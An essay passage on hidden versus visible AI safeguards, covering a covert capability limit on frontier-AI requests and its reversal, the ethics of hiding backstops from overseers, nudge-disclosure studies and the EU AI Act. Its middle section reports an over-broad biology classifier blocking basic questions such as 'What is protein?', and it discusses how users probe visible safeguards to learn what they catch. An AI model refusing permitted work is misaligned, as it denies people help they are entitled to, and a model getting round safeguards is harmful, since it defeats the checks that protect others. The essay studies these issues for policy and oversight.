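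Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier AI models differently. It wrote in Fable 5's original system card, a long document about the model's safety and abilities, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The model would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting some of its parameters. The affected topics included systems for training large models and the design of AI chips. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026).

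The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still says the company restricted these requests because it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous AI without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the company didn't expect the developers it worried about most to obey them. Unlike ChatGPT's switching, this safeguard was meant to protect people other than the user.

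The paragraph was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and a backlash began within hours. Late the next day, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified, as already happened with cybersecurity and biology requests. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

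### A bad answer or a safeguard?

Jonathon Ready, who runs a small travel app, explained the problem hidden restrictions pose for ordinary developers in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He had trained some of the app's AI components himself and couldn't tell where Anthropic drew the line between that work and frontier development. If Claude gave him bad advice, Claude might be confused, his problem might have no solution, or a hidden restriction might have affected the answer. He would need to know which it was to decide whether to explain the problem better, give up or use another tool.

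For most people, the safeguard would almost never have been the reason for a bad answer. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers are bad for ordinary reasons. If the safeguard acts on 0.03% of requests and always makes the answer bad, it causes only about one in 170 bad answers.

But Anthropic expected the affected requests to come mainly from a few organisations. If those were 0.1% of all organisations and each sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would act on about 30% of their requests and cause about 90% of their bad answers. Even if they each sent ten times the average, it would cause more than a third of their bad answers. Ready couldn't know whether his company was one of them, so the low overall figure gave him little reassurance.

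The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that suspicion among many users does more harm than the interventions themselves. He would rather have a visible fallback on 0.3% of requests, ten times as many as the hidden safeguard affected, than have people worry about 3% of their requests. If each visible fallback wastes five minutes, the worry wastes more time overall if it adds more than half a minute to each request people worry about. His percentages are only illustrations, and nobody seems to have measured how many people worried. But much of the harm would fall on people the safeguard never affected, as with programmers who wrongly suspect a hidden scan.

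Hiding a safeguard also makes a model harder to evaluate. Understanding AI reports that critics feared hidden safeguards would prevent academic researchers from testing Fable 5 properly. Testers can count fallbacks when they are visible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of practical coding tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, and the fallbacks probably explain much of the gap. If the safeguard had weakened the answers invisibly, outside testers would have seen only a lower score.

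### Safety or competition?

Some critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, asked in Interconnects why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier for AI development too. He thought the inconsistency made this safeguard look like a way to preserve the company's lead. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the safeguard strengthened the argument that companies use safety fears to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging other people's attempts.

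Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic probably had both motives and was entitled to stop customers from using its product to build a competitor. That may be right, but it doesn't justify secrecy, since a visible safeguard can also protect a company's business. Secrecy also makes the suspicion harder to dispel, because users who can't see when the safeguard acts can't share evidence of whether it stops dangerous work or mainly inconveniences rivals.

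An earlier dispute may also have made Anthropic's critics quicker to suspect the worst. Goldman notes that developers had complained that year about Anthropic's quiet changes to Claude Code, which they said had made the tool worse.

### Why a company might hide a safeguard from evaders

When Anthropic reversed its decision, it explained why it had hidden the safeguard. In a statement quoted in Willison's post on the reversal (2026), it said that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

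If users see a notice when a safeguard acts, anyone trying to get past it can learn which requests it catches. The company can make the safeguard broader to compensate, but then it will also catch more harmless requests. If the company hides the notice, people have less to learn from, so a narrower safeguard may be enough. This can work even when everyone knows the safeguard exists, so Anthropic could announce it and still expect some protection from hiding when the safeguard acted. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks Anthropic should have known that hiding the safeguard was unacceptable.

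A broad, visible safeguard can stop a model from answering even basic questions, as happened with biology on Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). When a journalist at Understanding AI asked "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. In August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic updated the classifier and reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, so most of the earlier fallbacks had been on questions that Anthropic was later willing to let Fable 5 answer.

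The biology safeguard was so broad only partly because it was visible. Anthropic also says that harmful and beneficial biology are hard to tell apart, and that misuse could be catastrophic. It still showed users when that safeguard acted. If it could accept the risk of probing there, it is hard to see why it had to hide the safeguard on AI development. Anthropic could reply that blocking nearly everything about AI development would have disrupted many ordinary programmers' work, and that it hid the safeguard to spare them.

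After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. By September 2026, however, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* listed frontier AI development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. The problem therefore seems to have been manageable, but the rates aren't given, so we can't tell whether the visible safeguard catches more harmless requests than the hidden one did.

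Mowshowitz also argues more broadly in Anthropic's defence that all AI companies limit their models in ways users can't see, because training discourages some kinds of answer. However, people can get used to limits that apply to everyone all the time. It would be harder to get used to a model that answers well until a hidden classifier limits it.

### What Anthropic tells users now

Anthropic has continued to disclose fallbacks in its later models. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 falls back, the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Users can also set the conversation to pause instead of switching models automatically. Developers who connect their own software to Fable receive a reason for the refusal. Opus 5.5 has a similar safeguard for frontier AI development, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that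 "All fallbacks are transparent".

The help pages list the kinds of request that may trigger a fallback, with examples, but not the exact rules. Users know that the safeguard exists and when it has acted, but people who want to evade it still have to guess exactly what it covers.

Visible fallbacks also let users help correct mistakes. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says these reports help it make the safeguards more precise. Without such reports, a hidden safeguard's false positives could last longer, even if there were fewer of them.

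To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic now charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, including those about frontier AI development. The charge discourages probing by making repeated attempts more expensive, and it does so without hiding anything. However, honest users also pay when the classifiers block their requests by mistake.

A fallback to an older model can make an AI system slightly less safe, whether or not users see the switch. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 (2026) reports tests in which switching slightly worsened behaviour on several measures, because the older model was less well aligned. The older model was also less capable of providing serious help with anything harmful.

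### What the cases reveal about secrecy and care

OpenAI and Anthropic hid different things from different people:

| | ChatGPT in September 2025 | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the safeguard was meant to protect | The user | Other people | Other people |
| How the company announced it | In a blog post, before testing began | In the system card | In a public statement and the revised system card |
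| When users could see that it had acted | Only if they asked | Never | Every time |
| What users received | An answer from another model | A weaker answer from Fable 5 | An answer from Opus 4.8, with a notice |

Anthropic hid the Fable 5 safeguard to stop people from evading it, not to keep honest users careful. Someone building a rival model has no reason to relax on learning that the safeguard exists. The case therefore provides no evidence about risk compensation, and its failure doesn't show that a hidden scan would fail to keep programmers alert. It does show that secrecy can harm people it isn't aimed at, because Anthropic couldn't tell Ready when the safeguard had acted without also telling anyone trying to get past it.

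The ChatGPT case is closer to the argument about care, because the safeguard was meant to protect the users themselves. A person in distress who knew about the switching might rely on ChatGPT to handle a crisis and put off calling a friend or a doctor. But OpenAI didn't give this as a reason for leaving the switches unmarked, and it had announced the plan in advance. OpenAI also didn't compare users who knew about the switching with users who didn't, so we can't tell whether knowing changed anyone's behaviour.

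Programmers may react less angrily to a hidden scan than users did in these two cases. OpenAI and Anthropic changed the answers people had asked for, and often paid for, while a scan that only holds back bad releases doesn't affect the programmer's own tools. But if the scan also silently repairs approved code, the programmer faces a problem much like Ready's.

Customers can complain publicly or switch products, whereas programmers may keep quiet about their employer. A company that hides a scan from its staff might therefore hear few complaints even if they have stopped trusting it. Trust may not return as soon as the secrecy ends. In Interconnects, Lambert praised Anthropic for changing course quickly but said this did not fully repair the broken trust.

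## Whether people must be told, and what they can consent to

A company might be wrong to hide a scan even if the scan keeps programmers careful, stays secret for years and never breaks down. Whether hiding it is wrong depends partly on how the company keeps the secret.

### Lying, staying silent and giving general notice

Suppose a company checks code again after a reviewer approves it. If a programmer asks whether such a check exists, a manager can lie and say no. If nobody asks, the company can stay silent. Or it can tell all its staff in advance that it may run further checks on releases and will not describe them.

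A lie is the hardest of these to defend. The programmer acts on a false statement from someone they have reason to trust. If programmers discover the lie, they may not believe the company's later assurances, even when it truthfully says that another system has no backup.

Silence is more ordinary, since no company tells its staff about every firewall and log file. But it misleads people who have good reason to expect to be told. If a company gives new programmers a diagram of its release process that leaves out the scan, they will believe there is no scan, even though the company has said nothing false. Silence is also harder to keep once someone asks. If a manager who usually answers questions about releases declines to answer this one, he has more or less confirmed that the scan exists. To avoid this, the company would have to refuse such questions whether or not it had a scan, as intelligence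 agencies refuse to confirm or deny their operations. Staff would soon notice the refusals, which would in effect give them general notice that there might be a scan.

General notice leaves people with more control. Programmers who know that their employer may be withholding something can object, ask their union to object, or leave. They still can't tell how much protection they have, so some will expect too much of it and others too little. The notice also has to be prominent enough for people to see. Anthropic disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard deep in a long document, which didn't prevent a backlash.

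### What people lose when nobody tells them

A programmer who knows that a scan is good at finding security flaws might spend less time checking for them and work on the pricing code instead, or go home on time. A company that hides the scan makes that choice for the programmer by controlling what they believe. In the simple model, someone who bears the whole loss from an error is better off knowing about the backstop. Programmers put customers at risk as well as themselves, so they have a weaker claim to choose how careful to be, but the extra checking still takes up their time.

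A related objection is that the company is managing its programmers instead of informing them. A manager who wants more careful reading can ask for it, explain why it matters, or allow more time for it. The programmers can then agree, argue or suggest something better. Programmers who don't know about the scan can't argue, for example, that reading less closely is a sensible use of time when an excellent scan backs up their review.

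The strength of this objection depends on why people become less careful. If a programmer would weigh up the scan and decide to skim, hiding the scan overrides that decision. But the people who overlooked faults when working with the robot Panda felt responsible and took just as long, so they don't seem to have decided to relax. Hiding the robot's results from people like them doesn't override a choice, and might help them do what they were already trying to do.

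Secrecy also makes people misjudge their responsibility. An overseer who believes they are the last check may work late, hesitate to approve anything, and lie awake after a difficult release, when the company could have relieved some of that worry by telling them about the backstop. If a defect gets past both the programmer and the scan, the programmer may accept all the blame when whoever built or maintained the scan shares it, and an investigation that keeps the scan secret can't correct this.

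Hiding a backstop can also damage trust if people find out. The best experimental evidence comes from research on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented, such as a box ticked by default, that steer people without removing options or changing their incentives much. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), a review of this research, reports that in some experiments people thought worse of whoever had set up the nudge when they learned about it afterwards. Some experiments in which people were told beforehand found no such effect. The choices were mostly trivial, so the damage could be greater when people discover that an employer has kept a secret from them for years.

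### Deception for the user's benefit

Designers sometimes deceive users to help them. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. The paper argues that researchers have concentrated on eliminating malicious deception and neglected the cases where deception does some good.

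Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes one of Adar's examples, a telephone switch that hid its failures by connecting callers to a wrong number. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. Vice's *If my smartphone was really that smart it would lie to me* gives another example, arm rehabilitation software that could understate a patient's progress so that the patient pushes further.

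The case for deceiving the patient is stronger than the case for deceiving the telephone caller. The patient wants to recover, the deception helps, and they would probably be grateful if they learned of it. The caller benefits much less. Redialling solves the immediate problem, but the caller forms a false belief about their own dialling, and the telephone company avoids complaints about its equipment.

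A hidden scan is closer to the telephone switch. The caller took the blame for the switch's mistakes and the programmer takes the credit for what the scan catches, so both misjudge how well they are doing. The programmer also gains little from the deception, since most of the benefit goes to customers and the company. The scan therefore hardly meets Adar and colleagues' definition, at least where the programmer is the user.

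Hiding a backstop fits the definition of benevolent deception better when the backstop protects the user. Someone who would put off seeing a doctor if they knew a chatbot had a safety net might be healthier not knowing. But the developer would be deciding what is good for the user while benefiting from the decision, and the user couldn't correct a mistake. A developer could reduce this problem by explaining the idea to a sample of users and asking whether they would want such a backstop hidden from them. If most said no, it would be hard to call the deception benevolent.

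### Protecting other people

The better defence of a hidden scan is that it protects customers. Nobody has a right to be careless with other people's safety, so a programmer can't complain much about losing the chance to be careless. The same is true of a driver who wants to know where the speed cameras are in order to drive faster between them.

This shows that the company may require programmers to read carefully, but not that it may keep the scan secret to make them do so. To justify the secrecy, the company would need to explain why more open methods wouldn't work. It could show programmers each month which defects they missed, withhold the scan's result until they have made their own judgment, plant defects for them to find, or send each caught defect back to the person who approved it. A company that has tried none of these can hardly say that protecting customers required secrecy.

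The defence also means that the company can't tell customers about the scan, because programmers would hear of it. Customers therefore can't ask how well the scan works, compare it with a competitor's, or say whether they would rather have a known scan and a smaller bill. Like the programmers, they would have no say in the secrecy, even though it is meant to benefit them.

Protecting customers is most convincing as a reason for secrecy when the harm would be severe and fall mostly on outsiders, and the secret is temporary. A hospital that discovers a fault in a drug-dosing system might reasonably add a hidden check that night and tell its staff a week later, once it has worked out what the check can and can't catch.

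### Agreeing in advance not to know

People often agree not to be told something. In a blinded medical trial, patients agree to receive either a drug or a placebo without being told which until the end. Many companies send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks the links. Staff may know that the company runs these phishing tests, but not which emails are tests.

A company could seek similar consent by asking new programmers to sign an agreement that it may run checks it doesn't tell them about. Some would probably sign willingly, since people who know they are easily distracted often welcome help. But employees depend on their employer for a living, so a signature on the first day is weaker evidence of consent than a patient's agreement to join a trial. It would be stronger evidence if programmers could refuse without penalty, or if their representatives had negotiated the policy.

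Trials have other protections that a company could copy. The secrecy has an end date, patients can withdraw, and a committee independent of the researchers can see the results early and stop the trial. For a hidden scan, an outside auditor could check each year that the scan still works and still needs to be secret. The company could also promise to tell programmers about any hidden check within, say, two years.

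However, the patients and the office workers know about the practice and lack only a detail of their own case. This difference matters because suspecting a check changes how carefully people work. An employee who thinks any email might be a test has a reason to look at every email carefully, while a programmer who thinks a hidden scan might catch any mistake has a reason to read less carefully. Asking for consent creates that suspicion, so it supports a phishing test but undermines a hidden scan.

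Someone who is always late has the same difficulty if they ask their partner to set the hall clock fast and not tell them by how much. They will soon guess that it is about ten minutes fast and leave ten minutes later.

Advance consent would work well in the missing trial described earlier, in which only half of the reviewers would know about a gate. Researchers could tell all the reviewers at the start that they are withholding some information, and reveal it at the end. Reviewers might guess what it is, but both groups would have heard the same warning, so the comparison would still be informative.

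### Could the company defend it openly?

Philosophers test practices that rely on secrecy by asking whether they could be defended in public. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society should assume that everyone will know what those principles are. Under Sissela Bok's test of publicity, in *Lying* (1978), liars should consider whether they could justify a lie to reasonable people in general, including those it deceives. Bok held that a democracy can justify only deceptive practices that people can debate openly and consent to in advance. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein turned Rawls's idea into a rule that governments should avoid any policy they couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to their citizens.

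The company might defend a hidden scan by telling its programmers, "We added a second check and didn't tell you, because we thought you would read less carefully and customers would suffer." Customers may well accept that. Some programmers would too, while others would feel insulted, especially those who would have read just as carefully. Still, a manager could make this argument to them directly, whereas a company that hid the scan to avoid questions about how often the scan has to act would be embarrassed to admit it.

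So a hidden scan may pass the test if the company only has to imagine defending it. Bok's version is stricter because people must be able to debate the practice beforehand. That debate would remove much of the reason for hiding a scan, since secrecy works only while programmers underestimate their protection.

Suppose the company announces that it scans one change in ten, without saying which, and that the scan catches half of the defects programmers miss. A programmer who believes this reduces care from 0.80 to 0.76. Harm falls to 12% for the scanned changes but rises to 24% for the rest, or 22.8% overall, compared with 20% if the company had no scan at all. If the company said which changes it scanned, harm would be 21%. Announcing the scan but hiding which changes it covers is therefore worse than both alternatives, because programmers take less care on every change while the scan protects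 only a tenth of them.

Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz (2021), in *To follow or not to follow the herd?*, reach a similar conclusion about government nudges. In their view, a nudge that stops working when people understand it is illegitimate if the government hides it and ineffective if the government doesn't. They treat continued compliance as a sign that people don't object.

That may be too strict for backstops. A programmer who relaxes after hearing about a scan hasn't necessarily objected to it, and may even be glad of it. But the dilemma does separate practices that can work when people know about them from those that can't. A company can announce that it withholds verdicts until reviewers have judged, or that it plants defects, and both practices can still work. If it announces a scan that was meant to be secret, the scan becomes an ordinary known one. It can still be worth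 having, particularly if it catches nearly everything or if programmers dislike being corrected by it.

### Do people resist an influence they know about?

The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark". Researchers have since tested this many times, mostly with default options.

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) had about 760 Carnegie Mellon University alumni and *New York Times* readers fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want near death. For five treatments, such as dialysis and a feeding tube, the form came with an answer already selected. This default was randomly set either to have the treatment and live longer or to decline it and be more comfortable. Some people learned about the defaults before they filled in the form and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled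 in a second form with nothing selected.

The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments:

| What people knew when they chose | Comfort selected in advance | Longer life selected in advance | Effect of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| That the form used defaults | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| That the earlier form had used defaults (second choice, nothing selected) | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

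The warning reduced the effect by about two-fifths but did not remove it. With groups of this size, the reduction could easily be due to chance. The test was also demanding, since the warning explained that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to treat the preselected answer as advice. But participants were highly educated, and their choices had no consequences.

In *Environmental Policy*, Bruns (2019) describes an experiment run with four colleagues and first published in 2018. The researchers gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and asked how much they wanted to give to a fund that buys and retires permits to emit carbon dioxide. Students kept the rest. Some saw an empty box, while others saw a button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount. Some of those who saw the €8 button also read that it might influence their decision,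 that it was meant to encourage higher contributions, or both.

| What students saw | Number of students | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | €1.82 |
| €8 default | 171 | €2.95 |
| Default, with a warning that it might influence them | 162 | €3.04 |
| Default, with its purpose | 39 | €2.92 |
| Default, with both | 41 | €2.85 |

The default raised gifts by €1.13, and none of the messages made a significant difference to that increase. Students who read the warning also didn't report feeling angrier or more pressured. But even in the largest comparison, the true effect of the warning could plausibly be anything from a fall of €0.55 to a rise of €0.73, so it might cancel almost half of the default's effect.

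*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications with nearly 16,000 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations. That advantage is doubtful, because it disappeared among studies that also had a group without a nudge. Two corrections for unpublished results showed no clear effect, while a third showed a larger one. Either way, the evidence gives little support to the idea that disclosure ruins a nudge.

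There have been exceptions. Michaelsen describes an experiment by Gråd and colleagues in which disclosure reduced the share of people who gave away part of a 50-cent bonus from 62% to 50%. He also points out that participants often don't take in the disclosure. In several studies, about half or fewer answered a simple question about it correctly. In another study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. People who were told about a nudge and people who weren't may therefore have known much the same things. Many participants were also paid by the researchers who wanted them to follow the nudge, which may have made them reluctant to resist.

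A larger problem is that 88% of the effects Bruns and colleagues pooled came from defaults. Learning that a box on a form was already ticked doesn't change what someone wants or make leaving the tick any harder, but learning about a scan gives them a new fact that bears on how much care is worthwhile. The nudge experiments therefore don't suggest that people would stay careful after learning about a backstop. They do suggest that people seldom rebel when a company openly tries to influence them, which is encouraging for a company that wants to be open about withholding verdicts or planting defects, since resentment was one way that openness could have backfired.

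### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. Article 13 covers what a provider (the company that develops an AI system) must tell a deployer (the organisation that uses it). Article 14 covers human oversight. Both apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or as a safety component of certain regulated products. Article 50 applies more widely and covers what companies must tell the public.

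Articles 13 and 14 don't apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need weren't ready, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, explains. The Council of the EU gave the changes its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The dates are now:

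| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Article 50, on informing the public | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), on marking AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market by August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13 and 14, for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

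Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. They must also receive "concise, complete, correct and clear" instructions (RGPD, *Article 13*) that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight.

Article 14(4)(a) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that lets overseers understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor how it works. Under paragraph 4(b), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

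The Act therefore tries to keep overseers careful by making them aware of automation bias, which is the opposite of hiding a backstop. The evidence for awareness alone is modest, since teaching Skitka's flight crews about both kinds of automation error reduced only one of them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that by concentrating on providers, the Act doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause the bias. For instance, a hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in an hour, and a provider's on-screen warning can't change that. They also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce.

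Article 50 requires less, and none of the following duties is about backstops. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. According to the European Commission's summary, deployers must tell people about deepfakes and the use of emotion recognition, among other things. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says people must receive this information clearly and no later than their first interaction or exposure.

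### What a provider could lawfully keep secret

Courts have not yet had a chance to interpret Articles 13 and 14, so the following reading of the text may be wrong in places.

Providers can probably hide more from ordinary users than from anyone else. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a chatbot company to say that the chatbot is an AI, but not that a second system checks its answers or that a different model has taken over, as happened with ChatGPT in 2025. Other laws may require more. EU consumer law, for example, prohibits misleading omissions, so a customer who pays for one model and unknowingly gets another might have a complaint.

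A provider would find it much harder to hide a backstop from an organisation that uses a high-risk system. For example, a hospital might buy an AI system for deciding which patients to see first, in which the provider has included a second model that silently corrects some of the system's mistakes. The accuracy figures in the instructions depend on this second model. If it fails, the system becomes less accurate, and the hospital can't watch for a failure it doesn't know is possible. The provider would probably have to reveal that the second model exists and how much the system depends on it, but could still withhold the source code and the exact rules for when the second model makes a correction.

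The hospital would have similar trouble hiding the second model from the nurses who oversee the system, since they are supposed to understand what the system can and can't do. Withholding the second model's verdict until a nurse has judged the case looks easier to reconcile with Article 14, because the nurse knows how the system works and sees the verdict in time to act on it. It is less clear whether Article 14 applies to a separate check that the hospital runs afterwards, because the article is about overseeing the high-risk system and the check may not be part of that system.

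A provider can keep very little from a regulator. It must prepare technical documentation for a high-risk system and give the authorities whatever they need to check that the system complies with the Act. They can demand the source code in some circumstances, and a provider can be fined for giving them incorrect or misleading information. The authorities have a duty of confidentiality, so a company can tell a regulator about a backstop without telling everyone who works with the system.

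Fewer of the Act's requirements apply to the programmer in the running example, because scanning code for defects isn't generally a high-risk use. That could change if the company used the scan to rank its programmers. AI systems intended for monitoring and evaluating workers are on the high-risk list, and once the rules for high-risk systems take effect, employers will have to tell the workers concerned before using one. Data protection law already applies. If the scan records which defects each programmer missed, that record is personal data, and the company generally has to tell programmers that it collects this data and why.
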